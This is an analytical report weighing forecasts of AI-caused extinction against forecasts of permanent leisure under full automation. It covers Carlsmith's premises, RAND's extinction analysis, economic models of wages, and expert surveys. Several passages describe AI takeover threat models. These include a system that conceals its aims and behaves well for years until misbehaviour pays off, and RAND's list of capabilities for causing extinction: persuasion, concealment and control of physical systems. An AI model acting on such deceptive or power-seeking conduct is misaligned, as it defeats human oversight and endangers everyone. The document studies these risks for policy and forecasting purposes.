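| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
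| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

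Changing any one factor by ten points has little effect on the total, but changes to several factors compound. Lowering each of the first five by ten points reduces the total to 1.8%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 12%. Using his own low and high values, Carlsmith got totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

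In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He said the individual probabilities had also changed but gave no new figures for them.

AI progress since 2021 bears most directly on the first two premises. If a reader is now certain that APS systems will arrive well before 2070 and that companies will have strong reasons to build them, Carlsmith's other numbers give a total of 9.9%. To justify a much higher total, the reader has to argue that alignment is harder, or human control weaker, than Carlsmith thought in 2021. A reader persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares might put 95% on each of the last four premises, which would give a total of 42% even with Carlsmith's original estimates for the first two.

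Other estimates of this type are just as unstable. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* revises an estimate of 3.38% from a year earlier. Its author had reached that earlier figure by multiplying the probabilities of eleven claims, which gave about 37.5%, and then discounting the result for possible biases because it seemed too high. The decimals suggest a precision that the method doesn't have.

Carlsmith's total also includes futures in which people lose power but survive, so it is not a probability of extinction. To get that probability, one has to multiply the total by the chance that such a loss of power kills everyone. If that chance were 50%, his original estimate would imply about a 2.6% probability of extinction.

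### Does doom need many steps, or does safety?

Multiplying many probabilities can make an estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any claim more than about 90%. Six claims at 90% have a product of 53%, and twelve have a product of 28%, so splitting the same story into more pieces lowers the estimated risk. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters can also go wrong by not fully imagining that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, for example, earlier precautions have failed badly, and a forecaster should expect later ones to fail more often too.

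Carlsmith himself grants that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for that. He also restated the argument with only three premises, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again yields about 5%. But he chose those numbers to agree with the longer version, so the match isn't independent confirmation. He adds that shortening an argument can hide steps that all have to happen.

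Soares objects to the direction of the argument because he thinks disaster can come about in many ways, whereas survival requires a long list of successes. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that, by asking how the world might avoid catastrophe, Carlsmith draws attention away from how it could ever reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias readers towards low estimates.

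The estimated chance of doom can depend heavily on whether doom or safety is treated as the outcome that requires several conditions to be met. If doom requires six conditions, each 80% likely given the ones before, its chance is 26%. If safety requires six conditions with the same odds, such as a workable alignment method, enough time to apply it and every leading company using it, then the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of doom is 74%.

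In principle the framing shouldn't matter, because a person whose probabilities are consistent gets the same answer either way. The disagreement is about whether people could recover from a failure. If they usually could, each step towards disaster is another chance to stop it, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes sense. But if the first serious failure would be final, people are safe only if everything goes right. Soares's case is strongest where many companies are building similar systems and a mistake by any one of them would be enough to cause disaster. However, Carlsmith's premises already allow for failure by any deployed system anywhere, so adding that danger to his total would count it twice. For six factors to give MIRI's 90%, they would have to average more than 98%, which requires great confidence at every point where the evidence is thin.

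### RAND's test of the last step

Most versions of the argument give little detail about the final step, in which everyone dies. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined that step in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The work was an analysis of scenarios, not the wargames and simulations described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

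The team considered three threats. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs.

An AI could plausibly cause human extinction through a pandemic, but some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too.

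The team's third case was deliberate interference with the climate. Warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. Industrial gases with a much stronger warming effect could in theory make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them produced on a huge scale without anyone stopping it.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A few thousand out of 8.3 billion is about one person in two million. The forecasting panels define a global catastrophe as the death of one person in ten, so a scenario can far exceed that threshold and still fall well short of extinction.

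The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, and both persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing for long enough to succeed. It would also have to keep operating after society had collapsed, without humans to run its power supply or repair its machines. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He finds it "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone, which is a weaker conclusion than his starting hypothesis.

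RAND's insistence on a deliberate objective conflicts with Soares's claim that people would die as a side effect, because the two assume different kinds of AI. RAND's AI exploits dangers that people already understand, so finding the last survivors is a separate and difficult task. In the Sable story, the AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, which would leave isolated communities nowhere to live even if nothing hunted them. The RAND analysis is therefore good evidence that a moderately superhuman system would struggle to kill everyone, but weaker evidence about a system with technology that no one can foresee. Nobody can examine such technology, so a claim that depends on it deserves less confidence.

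### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could also lose control of their future without a fight, by handing over economic, political and social functions to AI systems one at a time. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes the same possibility among the routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

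Kulveit and his co-authors argue that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people to do the work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a practical interest in healthy, educated citizens, and it can't easily ignore its own officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that interest would weaken. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions might lose business to companies that didn't, so each step in handing decisions to AI could look sensible to those who took it.

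These losses could reinforce one another. Owners of automated companies could use their wealth to influence laws, while AI systems wrote much of the news and advised politicians. People who wanted to reverse the trend would be working through institutions that depended on them less every year. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class such dangers as systemic, because they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. Their category includes enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

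This version avoids the most speculative parts of the five-step argument because it doesn't require AI to have alien goals or a secret plan. But it requires people to see their influence shrink over many years and fail to stop it. Voters could tax automated companies, claim part ownership of them or reserve some decisions for humans. States that live on oil revenue are an imperfect precedent. Many neglect their citizens, but Norway is a stable democracy with a generous welfare state.

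Gradual disempowerment adds more clearly to the risk of existential catastrophe than to the risk of extinction, because nobody has to die in it. Carlsmith's total excludes it because he counted only scenarios centred on AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions. Disempowerment could lead to extinction if machines and their owners eventually outbid ordinary people for land, energy and food, but that further step needs its own argument. It could also coexist with permanent leisure, if people lived comfortably without work but no longer decided anything important.

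### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the inference that capable AI will become powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades and under human control. Their view resembles what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over many human tasks without ending civilisation.

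In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from using those products across the economy. Inventions can come quickly, but organisations change slowly. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, because regulators and customers will demand evidence of safety. That leaves time to find faults while the stakes are still fairly low.

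They also argue that people can control a machine without giving it perfect goals. Banks, power stations and computer networks already limit what any one person or program can do. Operators can restrict an AI system's access, monitor it, require human approval for important actions and install automatic cut-offs. They would not give larger jobs to a system that misbehaved in small ones. On this view, a company would have to ignore many warnings before a badly aligned system could take over.

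Carlsmith expects some of the same protection. He thinks early failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he points out that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. But he gives reasons why the protection might fail. A system with long-term aims could behave well for years, until misbehaviour was worth the risk, so good behaviour in small jobs would be weak evidence of how it would behave in large ones. Safety measures that are expensive or reduce performance put careful companies at a disadvantage against careless ones. And if AI systems did much of the work of improving AI, capabilities could grow faster than people could learn from mistakes.

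The last of these replies matters most for the argument about slow adoption. Hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt AI, but a developer can use its newest system in its own laboratory as soon as it is ready. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't restrain that system, although outside monitoring and limits on its access might. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control therefore has to hold inside the AI companies, and Scribner's examples of agents acting maliciously on their own are a reason to doubt that it does.

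Kulveit and his co-authors raise a different problem, that people could delegate too much of their economy and government to AI. This could happen even if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect and never attempts a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that supervising AI will become a large part of human work. That is plausible only as long as companies find human supervision worth paying for or the law requires it.

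Someone who accepted most of the normal-technology argument could halve Carlsmith's probabilities for serious power-seeking and for that power-seeking leading to a loss of human control, which would lower his total from 5.1% to 1.3%. To get much closer to zero, they would need to be confident that humans will keep control even of systems that plan and deceive better than people do, and experience with earlier technologies hasn't tested that.

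## The economic argument for permanent leisure

The case for permanent leisure also depends on a chain of steps, though the people who forecast it rarely spell them out. There are four:

1. Machines become able to do all the work that people now do.
2. Output becomes plentiful.
3. The income from that output reaches everyone.
4. People then choose not to work.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Machines that could do every job might be too scarce to make anyone much richer. In a very rich economy, nearly all the income might go to the owners of the machines. And people with a generous income might keep working, as many rich people do now. Musk's version requires all four steps, but chosen leisure doesn't require the first, since higher pay could be enough.

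### Machines that can do everything

Musk expects millions of robots to do the physical work. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune that she too sees full automation as the future of labour, but she doubts his timeline of 10 to 20 years. The price companies pay for a million tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for, fell from $10 to $2.50 in the year to April 2025. Robots, though, remain expensive and specialised. Engineers have been improving machines since the industrial revolution, and Marinescu expects each further improvement to be harder.

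A single task that machines can't do could change the whole outcome. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name partly from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that things people find easy, such as seeing, can be very hard for machines. It considers an economy with unlimited computing power in which machines do all the mental work but one essential physical task stays human. If output follows the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard one in economics,

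output = *A* × (mental work)^(1 − β) × (physical work)^β,

then workers keep receiving the share β of all income, however good the machines become. If β were 0.3, total wages would stay at 30% of a rapidly growing economy. Workers would be rich, but they would still have to work, because nothing could be produced without them. The constant share comes from the choice of formula, and under other formulas it could change over time.

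Checking AI's work might also remain a human job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, limits growth.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines overcome all these obstacles. He defines AGI as the ability to do any useful work given enough computing power, or compute, including work that requires controlling physical machines. He thinks that even the human touch of a therapist only increases the compute required. He suggests that few patients would insist on a human if a system matched the best therapists in the world and was available at any hour. That is a guess, and some patients might well insist. But in his model, people could still keep some jobs that machines can do, because the compute is more valuable elsewhere.

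### Bottlenecks and growth

Economists who expect modest growth from AI mostly point to bottlenecks, which are tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls them weak links. He writes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

A simple calculation shows how much bottlenecks matter. Suppose that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a common assumption in these models. If a share *s* of all tasks, measured by value, becomes free and unlimited, output is multiplied by

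1 / (1 − *s*).

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Making half of all tasks free would double output, and making 90% free would raise it tenfold. Most of the gain therefore comes when machines take over the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to American data. They find that machine productivity in individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Past automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth rises to 13%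 a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation could come sooner than Jones allows for.

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so widely mostly because forecasters disagree about whether AGI is coming. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares high and low estimates and finds that AI researchers generally expect AGI while economists, with a few exceptions, do not. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and describes their results as "radically assumption-sensitive". A growth figure from one of these models therefore mainly reflects what the modelers believe about automation.

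Even with every bottleneck gone, output would depend on how many machines there were. In examples from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), automating everything only doubles output if an economy has as much machine capacity as human labour, but increases it elevenfold if it has ten times as much. After that, growth comes from building more machines, which could eventually run into limits on land, minerals or energy. In that case, the second step would fail even though machines could do everything.

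### Wages as full automation approaches

The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to protect workers. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one. By the same reasoning, people would keep some work as long as the machines could be used for something more valuable.

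The principle implies that people will have work, but not that they will earn a good wage. Unlike a surgeon, an AI system can be copied, and a company would not pay a secretary more than another copy costs. Restrepo shows that in the long run workers earn at most the value of the compute needed to replace them. He also explains why whole categories of essential work wouldn't stay with people. If they did, machines would produce more and more while people produced a fixed amount, and the human work would soon limit the growth of the whole economy. It would then be profitable to automate that work as well.

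Korinek and Suh describe how wages might get to that point. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises over time. Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer of those tasks. The productivity effect is larger early on, but the crowding effect later becomes larger unless people invest in new machines fast enough to keep labour scarce.

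In their model, labour stays scarce while the share of tasks that machines can do is below

capital / (capital + labour),

where one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour in any task that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In an example with those numbers, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85%, and by the time the economy reaches the threshold a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Workers can therefore lose most of their pay while there are still tasks that only people can do.

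Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, two of them based on Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AGI in 5 years | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
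| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly at first, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. The parameters imply that wages settle at about 36% of their starting level, so people who live only on wages would lose almost two-thirds of their income while the economy grew faster than ever before.

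Other assumptions change this result. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise with the rest of the economy. Workers do worse if scarce minerals account for a tenth of production, in which case wages peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

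Data from before full automation can't settle which outcome is more likely. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation should raise wages in twelve industrialised countries, including the United States, while reducing workers' share of output. They find that the falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Korinek and Suh's model would also predict this pattern early in automation, before the crowding of workers dominates.

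Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He argues that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level, because if they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as before and earn the old wages. But his pre-AGI economy has no compute. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks and make the remaining human work more valuable. In their model, the wage after full automation also equals the wage in an economy without machines, which is far below what workers earn at the start. Restrepo also concedes that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land.

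In both models, labour's share of output goes to zero under full automation. Restrepo illustrates this with estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that computers might eventually perform 10^54 in total. At the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the world's computing power. These estimates are very speculative, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of many billions.

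### Who would receive the income

If wages stop providing most people's income, those people will have to live on what they own or what somebody gives them. Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that earns all the wages and owns all the capital, so it can't be used to work out who would gain. In reality, many people own little or nothing that would provide an income. O'Neill and colleagues quote Hinton's prediction that AI under capitalism "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer". They argue that if AI replaces most labour, governments would need redistributive policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income.

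Musk's "universal high income" is supposed to solve this problem, but he has not said how high it would be, who would pay for it, whether it would reach people outside the countries where the AI companies pay tax, or what would stop a later government from cutting it. He told the Washington forum that money will eventually "stop being relevant", so it is unclear what a high income would consist of.

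If growth were fast enough, a government could afford to pay everyone a high income. Suppose it collects 10% of national output and divides it equally among a constant population. After twenty years of 18% growth, each person would receive about 2.7 times today's average output per head. After twenty years of 2% growth, each would receive only about 15% of it. Under Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, a fairly small tax could therefore make everyone rich by present standards. But a country that promised the same income before such growth arrived couldn't pay it.

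Even with a large payment, people might have all the software and manufactured goods they wanted and still struggle to pay the rent. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. Machines can build more robots, but housing also needs land, and they can't make more of that in central London.

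Restrepo mentions universal income as one way to share the gains. He also suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. People would then receive income as owners, which might be politically safer than an annual payment that each government has to approve. Both policies would require legislation, and Solomon told Fortune that finding the political will is a separate problem from showing the need. It would be safer to settle the ownership question while workers can still win concessions by threatening to strike.

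### Whether people would stop working

The fourth step is about how people use their time. A pay rise has two effects on the hours a person wants to work. The substitution effect encourages more work, because each hour off costs more in lost pay. The income effect encourages less work, because richer people can afford more of what they enjoy, including free time. If the two were equally strong, people would work the same hours however rich they became.

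Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, conclude that the income effect is slightly stronger. Their evidence includes hours worked per head in 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, which fell by a little under 0.5% a year. They put the general rate of decline at 0.3% to 0.5% a year, at which hours halve in around 175 years. Total hours per head in the United States barely changed after the Second World War, but only because many more people took jobs. Hours per worker kept falling, by about 0.2% a year after 1970. Boppart and Krusell consider Keynes "wildly off quantitatively" on hours but right about the direction.

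If productivity and pay grow by 2% a year, a decline in hours of 0.3% to 0.5% implies an elasticity of between −0.15 and −0.25. Elasticity here means the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in pay. With a middle value of −0.2,

new hours = old hours × (new wage / old wage)^(−0.2).

Under this rule people take about a fifth of any gain as free time and the rest as higher consumption. The rule fits American history fairly well. Output per hour has grown about eightfold since 1930, so if pay kept pace, the rule predicts that a 47-hour week would have shrunk to 31 hours, and the actual average is about 34.

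For hours to fall from 34 to Keynes's 15, wages would have to rise by a factor of (34/15)^5, or about 60. That would take a little over 200 years if wages grow by 2% a year, and about 22 years if they grow by 20%. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. The lowest value in the table below is an older estimate that Boppart and Krusell cite from a comparison of 18 countries.

| Elasticity | Wage increase needed for a 15-hour week | Years at 2% growth | Years at 20% growth |
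|---|---|---|---|
| −0.107 | 2,100 times | 386 | 42 |
| −0.15 | 230 times | 275 | 30 |
| −0.2 | 60 times | 207 | 22 |
| −0.25 | 26 times | 165 | 18 |

The 18 to 22 years in the last column, which is close to Musk's timeline, requires *wages* to grow by 20% a year, not just output. In Korinek and Suh's simulations with full automation, output grows almost that fast while wages collapse. With their parameters, wages can grow by as much as 18% a year, but only if some tasks always remain for people and machines take over about 9% of the rest each year. A rapid move to a 15-hour week through higher pay would therefore require people to stay indispensable, which contradicts the first step of the argument.

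Under this rule, higher pay alone also never brings hours to zero. Even if wages rose a millionfold, people would still work about two hours a week. Permanent leisure requires something else, most obviously income that people receive without working. Such income has an income effect but no substitution effect, because it doesn't raise the pay for an hour of work.

In a simple textbook model, a person has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, currently works 34 of them and has no other income. Their satisfaction depends on the logarithms of consumption and leisure, so the two effects of a pay rise exactly cancel. No pay rise would change their hours, but an unearned income of about 1.5 times their present pay would make them stop working. If their hourly wage also fell to 36% of its present level, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, an unearned income of about 55% of their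 present pay would be enough.

In that last case, the person stops working because the work pays so badly, and they could end up with little more than half of what they used to live on. So even if most people choose not to work, they may not live well. The model also leaves out every reason for working except money, and cash-transfer experiments are a better guide to how people respond.

### Why people kept working

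If pay has kept up with output per hour, a worker today could earn the average pay of 1930 by working about six hours a week. Hardly anyone works so little, and economists have several explanations.

One explanation for why people still work long hours is that they now buy things nobody could buy in 1930, such as mobile phones and heart surgery, and few would give these up for more free time. Another is that people compete for status. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the need to feel superior to them, and he conceded that the second kind might be insatiable. If families compete for houses near the best schools, higher pay for everyone just raises the price of the houses, and a parent who cuts their hours falls behind. People also compete at work, where someone who asks for a shorter week may lose a promotion to a colleague who doesn't.

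Dasdan argues that competition keeps firms from turning productivity gains into shorter hours. When productivity rises, each firm can shorten its hours or expand its output. A firm that shortens its hours risks losing customers to rivals that expand, so all of them expand, even if everyone would be better off with shorter hours. This could help explain why working time has fallen so little since the 1970s, but firms also competed in the century before, when it fell a great deal. Dasdan also cites research by Alesina and colleagues, who attribute most of the difference between American and European hours to labour regulations that European unions supported. If they are right, people can use politics to turn productivity gains into free time when bargaining alone fails.

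People also work for company and a sense of purpose. Korinek told Fortune that good relationships are a major source of satisfaction and that most of them currently come from work. That might keep people in jobs they no longer needed for the money. But Restrepo argues that work is meaningful partly because people know others depend on it. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his AGI world "we would not be missed". A job that a machine could do better might still give people company, but it would give them much less sense of purpose.

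These explanations describe why people want to work or feel that they must. Someone who expects full automation can reply that employers have needed people until now, and that machines better than people at everything would remove that need, whatever people preferred. The reply is largely right about full automation. If wages were tiny compared with income from capital, a job would do little to help someone buy a better house than the neighbours have, and firms that now compete by working their staff longer would buy more machines instead. So Keynes's failed forecast is weaker evidence against the end of jobs than against the idea that people will choose to stop working while their work is still valuable.

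Even then, employers might want some human work. Restrepo thinks people could keep jobs in hospitality, live performance and entertainment, because growth doesn't depend on automating those jobs and the compute might be more useful elsewhere. Wages in those jobs would not grow with the economy, since employers would switch to machines if workers became expensive enough. For everyone else, no longer being needed for work would bring leisure only if they had another income.

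## What surveys and forecasting panels say

The arguments for both forecasts rely heavily on judgement, and the people whose predictions reach the news are rarely typical of those who study AI. Surveys and forecasting panels collect many people's answers to the same question. These answers are still opinions, so they are better evidence of what a group believes than of how large the risk is.

Most published figures are medians, meaning half of the respondents gave a higher number and half a lower one. On extinction, the mean, or ordinary average, is usually much higher because a minority of respondents give very large numbers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 5% as the mean, so its readers could not tell how worried some of the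 researchers were.

### AI researchers on extinction

The 2023 survey is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series led by Grace, who found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four editions: 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Its best-known question is how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline. Because it combines extinction with disempowerment, the answers are estimates of existential catastrophe, and the probability of extinction alone can only be the same or lower.

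Of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023, 1,321 answered this version of the question. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

AI Impacts ran the newest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the details. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

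The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the two editions, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that far. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

Extinction is also not most respondents' main worry. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

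The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 survey, 34% said a faster global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have moved after the incidents of 2026, but the two surveys used different questions, so the size of any shift is unclear.

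### A tournament and a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, used a more demanding method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. They could win rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

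In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Months of discussion barely reduced the gap. The institute that ran the tournament later examined the causes of the disagreement with 22 participants and described the work in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. A check of the tournament's short-range questions found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

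The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and researchers at policy think tanks.

The panel's ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two assumed scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at most mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*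 (2026) gives the answers without an assumed scenario.

| Deadline | Slow scenario | No scenario assumed | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are far below the public forecasts. If the risk is spread evenly between 2030 and 2050, the middle column implies a chance of about 0.8% by September 2036, when Hubinger's ten years end. His estimate of more than 10% is at least twelve times as high, and he was forecasting the death of everyone. Even in the rapid scenario, the same method gives only about 2%.

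The panel does expect AI to cause serious harm on a smaller scale. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Some thought disasters of this size would lead governments to impose protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

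The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow scenario. So if progress is fast, the panel can give AI a fairly low absolute risk and still regard it as the largest danger humanity faces.

Medians hide a lot of disagreement here too. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more and another quarter gave about 30% or less. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, the year after the panel made its estimates.

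### How the wording changes the answers

Two surveys can both report a 10% risk from AI and be asking about very different disasters.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Who answered | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | LEAP experts | 62% |
| More than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses | Five years | Experts in an MIT project | 10% |
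| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | LEAP experts | 5% |
| Human extinction | 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% |
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | AI researchers, 2024 | 10% |

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the MIT estimate. More than 270 experts took part, and their 10% estimate applies only if developers and governments add no further safeguards. A million deaths, or about one person in 8,300, would meet the threshold, and so could a purely financial loss. The experts were not forecasting the end of humanity, although their number matches Hubinger's.

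The tournament is the best source for comparing catastrophe with extinction, because the same people estimated both. Its AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Both groups rated extinction about a sixth to a quarter as likely as catastrophe. If those ratios applied to LEAP's 5%, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be roughly 1%, or about 2% in the rapid scenario. LEAP's experts did not give these figures, and the tournament used a slightly looser definition of extinction, which included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

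The format in which people give a probability can affect their estimate even more than the event they are forecasting. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critical post from 2025, describes an earlier survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Some respondents gave a percentage and others gave odds in the form "1 in X". According to the post, this change of wording altered the estimates by a factor of 750,000, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 15 million. When people answer in percentages, 1% feels small and few would think of writing 0.00001%, but with odds it is as easy to write 1 in 10 million as 1 in 100.

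This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a survey's 5% literally. But the tiny number may not be right either, since examples of rare events, or the format itself, could push answers too low. People without a clear estimate in mind probably build one from cues in the question. Forecasters used to working with small probabilities should be less affected, which is one reason to give the tournament and LEAP more weight than a quick poll.

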